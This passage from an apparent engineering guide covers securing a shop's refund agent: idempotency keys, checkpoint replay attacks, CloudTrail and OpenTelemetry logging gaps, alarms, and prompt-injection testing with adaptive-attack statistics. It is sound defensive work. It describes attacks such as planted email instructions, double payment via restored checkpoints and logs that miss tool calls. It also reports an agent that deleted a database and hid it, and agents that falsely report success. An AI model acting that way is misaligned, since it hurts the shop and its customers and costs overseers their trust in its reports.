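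The details of the retry determine whether the key works:

| First request | Retry | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Key 1, 80 euros | Key 1, 80 euros | One payment |
| Key 1, 80 euros | Key 2, 80 euros | Two payments |
| No key, 80 euros | Key 1, 80 euros | Two payments |
| Key 1, 80 euros | Key 1, 79 euros | One payment; the service rejects the changed request |
| Key 1, 80 euros | Key 1, after the service has deleted it | Two payments |

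The fourth row applies to a service that compares the arguments, as the billing service in Li's simulation does. The last row means the shop has to know how long the payment service keeps keys. A host that comes back after a long outage should check the payment records before resending anything.

Some systems calculate the key from the request. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, compute it by hashing the agent's identity, the action, its arguments and a time period. If the model changes 80 euros to 79, the key changes and the service treats the retry as a new refund. The time period can cause the same problem. With ten-minute periods, a first attempt at 10:09 and a retry at 10:11 would have different keys. A key based on the order and the refund's number avoids both problems, provided the host increases the number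 only when the shop intends a new refund.

### Why the model shouldn't choose the key

Agents are fairly good at using keys. When every write in Li's simulation accepted a key, the agents attached keys in 98% of runs with a fault, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. In the tests with delayed requests, the agents retried 432 requests with the original key, and none produced a duplicate. In 56 other cases, the first attempt had no key, and 68% of these led to duplicates. In two cases, the agent made up a new key for the retry, and the action happened twice both times.

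A misleading label can also make a model choose the wrong key. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave models a timed-out request, its valid key and an explanation of how keys work. Some prompts also contained a second, invalid key. When the prompt called the invalid key an "Alternative key string", GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions. When the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key", Luna reused the valid key in only 10 of 40, chose the invalid key in 11 and left the problem unresolved in 19.

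Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time. The test covered only four software tasks with one decision each, and the word "recovery" suggests that the key is useful, so the result is weak evidence of how often this happens in practice. But the shop can avoid the problem by having the host add the key and overwrite any key that the model supplies.

### When the outcome stays unknown

Without a key, a retry is safe only if the host has proof that the first attempt has ended without effect and can't take effect later. Liu and colleagues judge retries by this rule. An order record that shows no refund isn't enough proof.

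As a precaution, Shivakumar and colleagues count an attempt towards Agenra's quotas even if nobody knows whether it worked. Suppose another 50 requests disappear before they reach the payment service, in addition to the 50 refunds with lost replies. With a quota of one, Agenra would refuse all 100 retries. The shop would make no duplicate payments, but 50 customers would have to wait until staff had checked the payment records.

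With an idempotency key, the host could resend all 100 safely. Agenra would still refuse the retries if each went through it as a new call. The shop could instead have Agenra authorize the refund once and let the software behind Agenra resend the identical request with the same key.

### Preview, then commit

Idempotency keys prevent repeated payments, but not a wrong first payment. The shop can guard against that by splitting the refund tool in two. `preview_refund` would return the order, the amount, the card and a preview number without moving money. `commit_refund` would accept only the preview number and pay exactly what the preview showed. The preview number can also serve as the idempotency key, as long as the agent can't issue the same refund twice by creating a second preview.

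A runtime can do something similar for tools that have no preview. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) groups an agent's calls into transactions. It immediately makes changes it can undo, such as a cancellable hotel reservation, but holds emails until the whole transaction is ready to become final. If a flight booking in the same transaction fails, Atomix cancels the hotel and discards the email.

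The researchers tested this with workflows that should have been abandoned before an email or similar message went out. The causes included failed tools, timeouts and outdated information. Each method faced 500 such cases:

| Method | Messages sent by mistake |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Undo earlier actions after a failure | 400 |
| Restore a checkpoint and try again | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
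| Atomix, with the message wrongly marked as reversible | 300 |

In a separate test, all the methods in the comparison delivered the 500 legitimate messages. Two older methods also sent no messages by mistake, but they needed more code for each tool. The last row matters most for the shop because it shows that holding back an action works only if someone has graded the tool correctly. The delay also means that the agent receives only a notice that the message is in a queue, so it can't use a tool this way if the next step depends on the real result.

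### Compensation and its limits

A *compensating action*, such as cancelling a reservation, counteracts an earlier action. To compensate for a duplicate refund, the shop would have to charge the customer 80 euros, which may require the customer's consent. The charge is another write, so it needs its own authorization and idempotency key. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises an earlier system, SagaLLM, for prompting a language model to find the right compensating action for each tool. The model could invent an action that doesn't work, so it is safer for the shop to specify these actions in code.

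Some effects have no compensation that restores the original situation:

| Effect | What the shop can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Changed file | Restore the previous version | Any action based on the wrong version |
| Refund to the wrong person | Ask the recipient or the payment service to return it | Perhaps the whole loss |
| Wrong email | Send a correction | The recipient has the first message |
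| Disclosed password or key | Replace it | Whatever someone did with it before then |
| Disclosed customer address | Inform the customer | The recipient still knows the address |

Research on agents has paid little attention to rollback. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information over long periods, found that only 27 of the 435 works it examined offered any way to roll back. The shop has to rely on the checks before the call to prevent disclosures.

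### Attacks that replay a payment

Many agent programs save *checkpoints*, copies of their state that let them continue after a crash. Restoring a checkpoint removes later events from the agent's state, but it doesn't bring back money or messages the agent has already sent.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, show how an attacker can exploit a retry to get paid twice. Their agent used LangGraph, a framework for building agents, to pay an invoice. A user approved the payment, and LangGraph saved a checkpoint. The next step paid the invoice and then requested a receipt from a server the attacker controlled, which returned an error. Because LangGraph saves a new checkpoint only after a step finishes, it had no record of the payment. The agent resumed from the old checkpoint, where the payment was approved but still pending, and paid again.

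Zheng and colleagues tested a similar attack on a simulated bank that could detect duplicates. The agent ran in Claude Code with the model Qwen3-32B and gave each transfer a unique reference number. After a forced crash, the agent no longer had the first number and generated a new one, so the bank's duplicate check, working as designed, accepted the second transfer. This happened in all 10 trials with a checkpoint and in none of the 10 without one. An attacker could repeat the crash and collect another payment each time.

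Zheng and colleagues also describe an employee who reuses an approval. A manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and the agent deletes it. The employee then restores the agent to its state just after the approval and has it delete another customer's data. In the experiment, both attempts succeeded when the server checked only whether the approval was genuine. The server rejected every attempt when it kept a list of used approvals.

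Saving the checkpoint at a different moment doesn't solve the problem. A crash between paying a refund and recording it can lead to a second payment if the host pays first, or leave the refund unpaid if it records first. Wu and colleagues caused a failure between these two steps in 96 workflows. Recording afterwards gave the wrong result in 90 of them, and recording beforehand did in 93. Because the failures were deliberate, these figures don't measure how often such failures occur.

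The shop can close the gap by recording the intended refund and its idempotency key before paying. After a crash, the host resends the refund request with the same key, and the payment service either pays it or returns the earlier result. This record and the list of used approvals have to be in a database that restoring the agent doesn't change.

Zheng and colleagues propose a more general defence, in which a proxy logs every irreversible call and, after a restore, a language model compares new calls with the log. They haven't built it, and the model could make mistakes. For a single refund tool, a fixed key based on the order is simpler and more reliable.

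### Running tools before the model requests them

*SPORK* (2026) found that agents spent 16% to 37% of their total running time waiting for tools in three sets of tasks. In *speculative execution*, software predicts the next tool call and runs it early, so the result is already available if the model requests that call. Otherwise, the software discards the result.

This can save a lot of time. In *Speculative Macro Commit for Faster Tool-Using Agents* (Liu, Kundu and colleagues, 2026), a small model predicted several steps and ran them on an isolated copy of the environment. This cut running time by 18.59% on simulated telecom support and by 44.9% on AppWorld, another set of agent tasks, though the agent completed slightly fewer of the AppWorld tasks. *TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) made programming agents 1.27 to 1.35 times as fast by running predicted calls in sandboxes and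 accepting the results in the original order, after checking that they were still valid.

Both systems depend on isolation. After a wrong guess, a system can discard a copy of a folder, but a payment service has no copy of the customer's bank account to discard. *AOSpec* (2026) therefore excludes effects that its sandbox can't isolate. Those should include web searches, since the query is sent even if the guess is wrong. The refund agent could safely look up order 7731 as soon as the email arrives, if the lookup passes the usual checks, but it should never run `issue_refund` on a guess.

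## Logging both kinds of call and joining the records

Suppose the payment service has recorded two refunds of 80 euros on order 7731. The model may have requested the refund twice, a network library may have retried the request, or somebody may have restored an old checkpoint. The payment records can look the same in all three cases. To find the cause, the shop also needs records from the model service, the host and the tool gateway, and a way to match them.

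### What AWS records by default

Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs both models and a tool gateway, and logs calls to both with a service called CloudTrail. By default, CloudTrail records management events, which mostly concern the setup of an account, such as creating a gateway. Data events concern work done with a resource, such as reading a stored file. CloudTrail records these only if the customer turns them on, and AWS charges extra for them.

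AWS CloudTrail classes a model call as a management event or a data event depending on the endpoint. Ordinary model calls to the `bedrock-runtime` endpoint are management events, according to AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*. Those to the newer `bedrock-mantle` endpoint, which works with OpenAI's and Anthropic's programming libraries, are data events, according to AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail*. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway event types* also classes calls through AWS's tool gateway as data events.

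| Operation | Event name | Recorded by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Model call, `bedrock-runtime` | `InvokeModel`, `Converse` and their streaming versions | Yes |
| Model call, `bedrock-mantle` | `CreateInference` | No |
| Call to an agent that AWS runs | `InvokeAgent`, `InvokeInlineAgent` | No |
| Tool call through AgentCore Gateway | `InvokeGateway` | No |
| Connecting a new service to the gateway | `CreateGatewayTarget` | Yes |

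Suppose the shop runs its refund agent on AWS with default settings and sends all three tool calls through AgentCore Gateway. If the agent uses `bedrock-runtime`, CloudTrail's event history will contain the four model calls but none of the three tool calls. Staff could use the history to confirm that the agent used a model, but not that it requested a refund from the payment server. If the agent uses `bedrock-mantle`, the history will contain none of the seven calls.

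A company can therefore lose records by moving its agent to the newer endpoint. By default, CloudTrail would record a flood of `InvokeModel` requests like the one in the May 2026 intrusion, but not the same requests sent through `bedrock-mantle`. Turning on data events would record them under a different source name, so searches and alarms that filter on `bedrock.amazonaws.com` will still miss them.

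The shop can record its tool calls by adding this selector to a trail, CloudTrail's term for a configuration that stores events:

```json
{
  "Name": "Tool calls through the gateway",
  "FieldSelectors": [
    { "Field": "eventCategory", "Equals": ["Data"] },
    { "Field": "resources.type",
      "Equals": ["AWS::BedrockAgentCore::Gateway"] }
  ]
}
```

The shop needs another selector for `bedrock-mantle`. AWS describes one of its sample commands as logging all Bedrock data events, but the command covers only four resource types and leaves out the gateway, `bedrock-mantle` and inline agents. The shop also needs a trail to keep any records for more than 90 days, because the event history goes back no further.

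### Two sample records, field by field

AWS publishes a sample record for each kind of call. The sample for a successful tool call is in *Understanding Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway CloudTrail events*.

| Field | Model call | Tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Event name | `InvokeModel` | `InvokeGateway`, with the method `tools/call` |
| Caller | User `userxyz`, with an access key ID | `anonymous`, with token claims in a later field |
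| What ran | `stability.stable-diffusion-xl-v0` | `SmithyTarget___ListTables` |
| Input | No prompt | `arguments: REDACTED` |
| Output | `null` | `isError: false`, `content: REDACTED` |
| `readOnly` | `false` | `false` |
| Identifiers for matching | `requestID` | `requestID`, `downstreamRequestIds` |

The model call's record shows which credential called which model, when, and from what address. It doesn't include the prompt or the answer, so it can't show whether the model read a malicious email or requested a refund.

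The tool call's record contains the name of the tool but not its arguments or result. If the shop's refunds went through this gateway, the records of successful refunds of 80 and 800 euros would differ only in their times and identifiers. `isError: false` means that the tool server reported no error, but it doesn't prove that the money reached the right card.

The caller is `anonymous` because the gateway authenticates callers with a signed token instead of AWS credentials. An investigator who searched for `userxyz` would find the model call but not the tool call. CloudTrail keeps some of the token's claims, including `sub`, which identifies who the token represents. If every run used one shared service account, `sub` would be the same for all staff, which is another reason to use the delegated tokens described earlier. In the sample, AWS's customer had issued the token six seconds before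 the call. The token was valid for an hour and allowed both reading and writing.

The `readOnly` field can easily mislead a reviewer because it evidently describes the `InvokeGateway` operation in general, not the tool behind it. The record for a tool called `ListTables`, which presumably only lists tables, has `readOnly: false`. AWS's sample record of a connection that the gateway refused because of an invalid token has the same value, although no tool ran. A search for `readOnly: false` would return `get_order` along with `issue_refund`, so the shop has to look up each tool's name in its own list of grades.

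Refused calls are also easy to miss. Most AWS records put errors in a field called `errorCode`, but the gateway puts them inside `responseElements`. An alarm that checks only `errorCode` for denied requests will miss the gateway's refusals.

### Streamed calls appear more than once

When a model streams its answer, CloudTrail adds a second event after the stream ends. This event contains the number of tokens and the region where the model ran. In AWS's sample, the call used 18,694 input tokens and 356 output tokens. CloudTrail recorded it in `us-west-2`, but the model ran in `us-east-1`. The `parentRequestId` field links the second event to the original call.

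Both events have the same event name. If the trail also records Bedrock data events, it receives a copy of each, making four events for one call. The shop's 500 tickets a day produce 2,000 model calls, which could become 8,000 events if the agent streams its answers. To count the calls correctly, the shop should include only events with the type `AwsApiCall` and the category `Management`.

### Separate spans for model calls and tool calls

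CloudTrail doesn't cover the refund rule in the shop's host or the payment at another company. The shop can connect these records with OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring software. Its basic record is a *span*, which contains the start and end time of one operation and named fields called attributes. Spans from the same piece of work share a trace ID, and each can include the ID of the span that started it.

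OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines different spans for the two kinds of call:

| | Inference span | Tool span |
|---|---|---|
| Example name | `chat`, followed by the model's name | `execute_tool issue_refund` |
| Usual attributes | Provider, model, response ID, token counts, reason for stopping | Tool name, tool type, call ID |
| Attributes that need an opt-in | Instructions, messages, tool definitions | Arguments, result |

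A third kind of span, `invoke_agent`, can enclose both. According to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, it can include the agent's name and version and a conversation ID. The refund run would then look like this:

```
invoke_agent support-agent
    chat                         model call 1
    execute_tool read_email      call_1
    chat                         model call 2
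    execute_tool get_order       call_2
    chat                         model call 3
    execute_tool issue_refund    call_3
    chat                         model call 4
```

The model's refund request contains the identifier `call_3`, and the tool span can have the same identifier in `gen_ai.tool.call.id`. The inference span includes that identifier only if it records the model's output, which OpenTelemetry doesn't do by default. An investigator can still match the spans by their order if the model requests one tool at a time, but not if one response contains two refund requests. The host can fix this by adding the requested call IDs to the inference span as an extra attribute, without the surrounding text.

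A library may create the inference spans automatically, but OpenTelemetry notes that applications often run tools in their own code. So the shop's programmers may have to add the tool spans themselves. If they don't, the trace will contain four model calls and no tool calls, much like the default event history.

These definitions are still changing. In June, version 1.42.0 of the general conventions moved the AI definitions to a separate repository (Datadog, *OpenTelemetry News*, 2026). As of August 21, the new repository still had the status "Development" and no official release (Wang, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, 2026).

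Renaming a log field can break an alarm that searches for the old name. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists the changes in each version of OpenTelemetry's conventions, and version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. OpenTelemetry said existing libraries should keep using the old names unless the user opts in to the new ones. If half of a company's agents use an older library, a search for only the new name can therefore miss them. The company should pin the version it uses and test its searches whenever it upgrades.

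Tracing systems also often keep only a sample of traces to save money. If the shop kept 10%, it would have no trace for nine out of ten refunds. Refunds therefore need an audit log that keeps every record and includes the trace ID, so that staff can look up the trace if it still exists.

### Carrying the trace to a tool server

The payment server can add its spans to the same trace only if it receives the trace ID. In the July 2026 version of MCP, Model Context Protocol (2026) documented standard names for this information. The host puts it in the `_meta` part of the `tools/call` message:

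```json
"_meta": {
  "traceparent":
    "00-7731a0c2e54f4d1b9c3e8f6a2b5d5512-a1f04417c09e2d83-01"
}
```

The longest part of the `traceparent` value is the trace ID, and the part after it identifies the span that made the call. The payment server creates its own span under the caller's and can pass the trace ID on to the payment service. Model Context Protocol kept the name `traceparent`, without the prefix that such keys normally need, because existing software already used it.

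The trace ID matters more now that MCP has no session ID. In older logs, the session ID could be used to group an agent's calls, and OpenTelemetry still lists an attribute for it. The MCP message number can't replace the session ID, because Model Context Protocol specifies that a client that loses its connection while waiting for a response must resend the request under a new number. Messages 3 and 4 may therefore be two attempts at the same refund, which the idempotency key would reveal.

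Strands Agents, a library for building agents, adds the trace information to outgoing tool calls. With version 1 of the official Python MCP library, Strands' server-side support works only if the server runs in the same process as the agent. Version 2 of the MCP library itself passes on the information.

A trace can also carry the user's identity. Kube Agentic Networking's *0033 Observability*, a proposal for agents on Kubernetes, would put the ID of the user who delegated authority in *baggage*, extra data that travels with the trace ID. The user ID makes searching easier, but the payment server shouldn't use it to authorize a refund, because anyone who can send a request can write any user or trace ID in these fields. The server should take the identity from the signed token instead.

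### The refund from request to payment

With all these records, the shop can follow the 80-euro refund from beginning to end. The times and identifiers here are invented.

| Time | Record | Contents | Link to the next record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Start of the run, from the host | Staff member 14, ticket 5512 | Trace ID |
| 10:02:19 | Model call 3, from the inference span | Model name, response `resp_83`, requested call `call_3` | `call_3` |
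| 10:02:19 | Tool request, from the host | `issue_refund`, order 7731, 80 euros | `call_3` |
| 10:02:19 | Policy decision, from the host | Allowed by refund rule version 12: price 80 euros, original card, no earlier refund | Key `order-7731-refund-1` |
| 10:02:20 | Tool call, from the tool span and the gateway | Identity `support-tools`, token for ticket 5512, no error | Key `order-7731-refund-1` |
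| 10:02:21 | Payment, from the payment service | Refund `rf_2291`, 80 euros to the card ending 4417 | |

An investigator will usually start with the payment and work backwards. The idempotency key leads to the tool call and the policy decision, `call_3` leads to the model's response, and the trace ID leads to the staff member and the ticket.

The shop can connect CloudTrail to this chain if the host saves the request ID that AWS returns with each response. On `bedrock-mantle`, the host can also put a run ID in the request's metadata, which CloudTrail copies into its record. AWS lists metadata among the logged fields for requests in OpenAI's format but not for those in Anthropic's.

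The host has to log each policy decision itself, because OpenTelemetry's list of standard operations includes none for authorizing a call. It should log refusals as well as approvals, and each record should identify the rule applied and the facts used to apply it. AWS's CloudTrail records can lack this kind of detail for content filters, which AWS calls guardrails. When several guardrails check the same text, the record lists their findings without identifying which guardrail made each one.

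With these links, the shop can also find the likely cause of the two refunds on order 7731:

| Records behind the two payments | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Two call IDs and two policy decisions in one run | The model requested the refund twice, and the rule allowed both |
| One call ID and two tool spans | The host retried without a working idempotency key |
| One call ID, one tool span and two gateway records | A network library resent the request |
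| Two traces with the same approval or saved state | Somebody restored a checkpoint |
| One payment with no tool call at all | Somebody paid it by another route |

### The minimum set of fields

Each field in the audit log should answer a question that the others can't.

| Field | Question that fails without it |
|---|---|
| User and ticket | Who asked for this work? |
| Trace ID | Which email and order lookup came before the refund? |
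| Model and response ID | Which model wrote the request, and which provider record matches it? |
| Call ID | Which of several tool requests led to this tool call? |
| Tool name and server address | Was this the shop's `issue_refund` or another server's tool with the same name? |
| Order, amount, currency and destination | Was the refund 80 euros to the original card or 800 to a new account? |
| Decision, rule version and facts | Did the rule allow the call, or did the host skip the check? |
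| Approver and approved values | Did a person agree to this exact refund? |
| Calling program's identity | Did the host send the call, or did a shell? |
| Idempotency key and attempt number | Is this a new refund or a retry? |
| Result and payment ID | Did money leave the account? |
| Time | What happened first? |

The last field requires synchronised clocks. CloudTrail files aren't in chronological order, and if the payment service's clock is three seconds slow, the refund will seem to come before the decision that allowed it.

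The records should also come from more than one system. An attacker who controls the host can write a false policy decision, but will find it harder to change the gateway's and the payment service's records as well. The shop can store copies of the host's records in a separate account where the host can add records but not delete them.

### Different alarms for the two kinds of call

Alarms for model calls can rely mainly on usage totals and short lists of expected models and regions. The shop expects to use about 5 million tokens a day, with one model in one region, so it can set alarms for 10 million tokens in a day and for any call to another model or region. These alarms would detect most thefts of a model key, even if the thief never used a tool.

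The shop should take the token alarm's counts from the model gateway, because CloudTrail's added events contain token counts for streamed calls, but its sample record for an ordinary `InvokeModel` call has none. For streamed calls, a region alarm should check the region where the model ran, which may differ from the region that recorded the call.

Like the token budget, neither alarm would detect dishonest refunds. Forty false refunds of 80 euros in one day would cost the shop 3,200 euros but use only 8% of its normal daily tokens. The shop needs to examine which tools ran, with what arguments, on whose records and in what order:

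| What to check | Example that deserves an alarm |
|---|---|
| Tool | The support agent calls a tool it has never used before |
| Arguments | The model requests a refund far above the price |
| Target | Several refunds go to the same card, or a fetch goes to an unfamiliar website |
| Sequence | A refund has no order lookup before it, or one run looks up 30 customers |
| Refusals | The host refuses ten calls in one run |

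The redacted gateway records are enough for the alarm on unfamiliar tools and for some of the sequences. The shop needs the host's own audit log for arguments and targets. The refund rule should already have rejected a refund above the price, but an alarm alerts staff that somebody may be testing the limits.

Comparing records also helps, because every refund from the agent should have a payment record, a tool call and a policy decision. A tool call without a decision suggests the host skipped the rule or another program used the host's identity. A payment without a tool call may be a manual refund, so the shop should first exclude refunds that staff issued. A decision without a payment may mean the request got lost, and staff should check before anyone tries again.

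Alarms for tool calls will probably produce more false positives, because legitimate tickets vary so much. With 1,500 tool calls a day, an alarm that wrongly flagged 1% of them would raise 15 false alarms daily. So the shop should start with rare and serious events, such as a payment with no policy decision, and add alarms for unusual behaviour once it knows what is normal.

AWS also sells GuardDuty, which analyses CloudTrail records for suspicious activity. AWS's example is a user who logs in from a new location and removes the guardrails or changes where a model gets its training data. Such alarms protect the model service, but the shop still has to define what counts as a suspicious refund.

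### The privacy cost of complete records

If the shop stored every prompt, argument and result on its spans in case an investigator needed them, it would store the kettle email four times, once in the result of `read_email` and once in each of the inputs to model calls 2, 3 and 4. At 500 tickets a day, the shop would store 2,000 copies of customers' emails daily, or 180,000 over 90 days.

OpenTelemetry advises libraries not to record prompts, outputs or instructions by default. For companies that need them in production, it recommends storing the text separately and putting only a reference on the span. Engineers can then investigate slow responses without permission to read customers' emails. But OpenTelemetry also says libraries should send text to this storage whether or not the trace is kept, so a company that keeps 10% of its traces might still store the text from all of them unless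 it adds its own filter.

The choice should depend on the tool. For `issue_refund`, the order number, amount and destination are short, and an investigator can do little without them. For `read_email`, the ticket number is usually enough because the original message is already on the mail server. Search queries and shell commands can contain almost anything, so the shop should put them in the restricted storage and delete them sooner.

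The shop could also store a hash of the email to check later whether the mail server still has the same text. Hashing a short value offers little privacy, because anyone can hash all 10,000 four-digit order numbers and compare the results. A hash that uses a key prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

Deleting prompt text makes some errors harder to explain. If a model requests an 800-euro refund for an 80-euro kettle, the tool call's arguments show the amount, but only the prompt can show which sentence probably caused the request. The shop could keep full prompts for 14 days, and longer only when the host refuses a refund or somebody disputes one.

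Personal data can also end up in fields that look technical. AWS warns customers not to put secrets in `bedrock-mantle` metadata, because it copies that metadata into CloudTrail unchanged. It also recommends using a random identifier rather than an email address in the `sub` claim. Baggage may go to every service that handles the call, so the host should remove user IDs from it before a request leaves the company. Wang, whose company sells an AI gateway, describes a setting that removes prompts and answers from exported traces but keeps token counts and timing. He advises customers to check the remaining attributes.

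Stored prompts can contain planted instructions, which are still dangerous if another agent reads them. If the shop uses an agent to search its logs for suspicious refunds, that agent should have no tools that can pay money, send messages or delete records.

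## Testing whether the controls hold

A reviewer can easily overlook a gap like the missing currency check in the refund rule. A tester will find it in minutes by requesting a refund of 80 pounds on an 80-euro order in a copy of the system, then checking the payment records.

For most of these tests, the tester can replace the model with a short script that sends the host the required tool request, so the result doesn't depend on whether a model makes a particular mistake. The test copy of the system should have the same rules, firewall settings and software versions as the real one, but use a test account at the payment service.

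Each test that checks whether a call is refused also needs a matching call that should succeed. Otherwise, a payment service that is down would seem to pass every test for forged refunds, because it issues no refunds at all.

### Tests for model calls

| Test | Action | Expected result | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired key | Save a copy of the host's `support-model` credential and use it after it expires; also try an old provider key that the shop has deleted | Both calls fail, and a call with a current credential works | The refusals, and the provider's usage record showing no tokens for either call |
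| Exceeded token budget | Set a test budget of 10,000 tokens and send five calls, each with 2,000 input tokens and an output limit of 500 | Four answers and one refusal | The gateway's running total and the provider's token count |
| Disallowed model | Request Claude Fable 5.2 when the allowlist contains only Claude Opus 5.5 | A refusal and an alarm | The refusal, the alarm and the provider's usage for each model |

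The fifth call in the budget test should fail however short the answers are, because the first four use at least 8,000 input tokens. That leaves at most 2,000, and the fifth call could need 2,500. The tester should then reset the budget and send 20 of these calls at once. If more than four get through, the gateway is counting tokens only after the answers arrive.

The tester should also confirm that the host can't reach the provider except through the model gateway. Another test is to use up the marketing department's budget and confirm that customer support still works.

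### Tests for tool calls

| Test | Action | Expected result | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged argument | Have the script request 81 euros on order 7731, which cost 80 | The host refuses | The policy decision, and payment records showing no refund |
| Call that avoids the gateway | Try to connect to the payment server from the host and from the shell sandbox | Both connections fail | The firewall's record, and a payment server log with no request |
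| Changed tool definition | Add a harmless sentence to the description of `issue_refund` on the test server | The gateway holds the change for review | Both hashes, and the next model input without the new sentence |
| Lost reply | Let an 80-euro refund reach the payment service, then drop the reply | The host retries, and the customer receives 80 euros once | The payment records and the idempotency key of each attempt |
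| Blocked destination | From the shell sandbox, send a made-up phrase to an outside server that the shop controls | The phrase doesn't arrive | The firewall's record and the outside server's log |

Each forged request should break only one condition. The earlier request for 800 euros to a new account broke two, so the host would still refuse it even if someone had deleted the amount check. The tester therefore needs separate requests for 81 euros to the original card, 80 euros to a new account, a second refund of 80 euros, a refund of minus 80 euros, and a refund of 80 pounds.

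The tester should also check each layer separately. For example, if the tester turns off the host's rule and requests 150 euros, the payment service should refuse. Without this test, nobody will know whether the payment service's limit works.

To test the call that avoids the gateway, the tester should use the agent's credentials outside the agent's program. *Mapping the Agent Before Anyone Attacks It* (Stevens, 2026) describes an agent that should only read from a Google database, although the same server offers a tool that can write. A check inside the agent's program can stop a misled model from calling the write tool, but other code in that program could use the credential directly. Stevens therefore relies on Google's access permissions to block the agent from using the write tool. A separate script can test those permissions by calling the write tool with the agent's credential. Google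 should refuse the call.

The blocked-destination test also applies to the page that displays the agent's report. The tester adds the URL of an image on the outside server to the report, opens the page and checks whether the browser requests the image.

A permission can also change during a run. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), written by Australia's cyber security centre with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns about systems that check permissions only at start-up. In its example, an attacker takes over a scheduling component in a customer support agent, uses cached permissions to reach account functions, and then moves on to the agents for billing and refunds. The shop can test for this weakness by withdrawing the staff member's refund permission after `get_order` has run and checking that the refund that follows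 fails.

### Checking the payment records

An agent's final message is weak evidence of what happened. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes an agent on the programming platform Replit that deleted a production database. According to Replit's chief executive, the agent then hid the deletion and lied about it. Agents can also be wrong without any sign of concealment. In most of Li's runs with a duplicate action, they reported success.

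The tester should record the state of the payment account before and after each test and compare the two. The comparison has to cover the whole test account, because a forged request may have paid out on a different order. For the lost-reply test, the tester should check the account again after the longest delay the payment service allows, since a late request can still take effect. ASD's ACSC similarly recommends independent monitoring systems that compare agents' reports with system logs.

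An error message can also mislead. If a refund goes through but the reply is lost, a test that counts error messages would record the refund as blocked.

### Why a 1% attack rate can still be unsafe

The script can show that the host refuses a particular request, but not how often a planted instruction will lead a real model to make that request. To estimate this, the tester has to run the agent many times on emails with planted instructions and count the runs in which the model makes the request.

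Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and no attempt affects another. The chance that all 100 attempts fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 300 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 26% |

An attacker can easily send 100 emails. Whether the shop can accept these odds depends on how much the attacker can take in one successful attempt. If the payment service caps each refund at the order's price, the attacker might get 80 euros, but if one call could empty the account, even a 0.1% success rate would be far too high.

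A test with no successful attacks doesn't prove that the attack success rate is zero. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no successes in 300 independent trials would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and higher rates would make it even smaller. The tester can therefore report an upper bound of about 1% at 95% confidence. More generally, the 95% upper bound after n trials with no successes is about 3/n, unless n is small.

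| Earlier test with no successful attacks | Trials | Upper bound if the trials were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Agenra, sending a report | 20 | 14% |
| ToolFence on AgentDojo | 609 | 0.49% |
| TraceGrant on AgentDojo | 949 | 0.32% |

At 0.32% per attempt, 100 attempts would still have a 27% chance of at least one success. To show with the same confidence that this chance is at most 1%, the shop would need about 30,000 trials with no successes. Few companies will run that many, which is a good reason to rely on a fixed rule for the refund itself.

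### Attackers who adapt

Real attempts are rarely independent. An attacker who sees that an email failed can change it before trying again, so the chance of success may rise with each attempt. Once an email works, the attacker can reuse or sell it, and later attempts may succeed far more often than 1% of the time.

Trials in a test can depend on one another too. If all 300 emails are slight variations on one attack, a model that resists the first will probably resist the rest. The test then provides a lot of evidence about that attack but very little about others. The AgentDojo trials have this problem to some extent, because they reuse the same tasks and attacks in many combinations.

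Two studies from 2025 compare fixed attacks with ones designed for a particular defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and against prompts that make a model ignore its safety training. In their original evaluations, most of these defences had attack success rates near zero. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

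*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defences for agents that read outside text. Attacks adapted to the defences succeeded more than 50% of the time against all eight. The researchers used small open models and could inspect the models' weights, which an outsider attacking a commercial model can't do. The 50% figure is therefore a poor estimate of what the shop would face, but the study shows that a defence that does well against fixed attacks can fail when attackers adapt to it.

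*The Attacker Moves Second* tested defences that relied on prompts, extra training or detection of suspicious text. It didn't test a fixed rule about a tool's arguments, so it doesn't show that such a rule would fail. The scripted tests are the better check of the refund rule because they assume that the attacker already controls every request the model writes.

For the tests with a real model, the shop should tell the testers how its defences work, show them each refusal and let them try again. It can then count how many harmful goals they achieved within, say, 100 attempts per goal. Reporting that the testers achieved 4 of 20 goals is more informative than reporting a 0.2% success rate over 2,000 attempts, although both could describe the same test.

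ASD's ACSC warns that minor changes in wording can change the results of current agent evaluations, and that agents may behave differently when being evaluated. The planted emails should therefore look like ordinary tickets.

### Counting blocked legitimate work

Like AgentDojo, the shop should measure completed work as well as blocked attacks. It needs a second set of tests made from legitimate tickets, including awkward ones, such as a customer who asks for half the price back or mistypes the order number. Suppose it tries two settings on 100 attacks and 300 legitimate tickets:

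| Setting | Attacks blocked | Legitimate tickets completed | Legitimate tickets blocked per day, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
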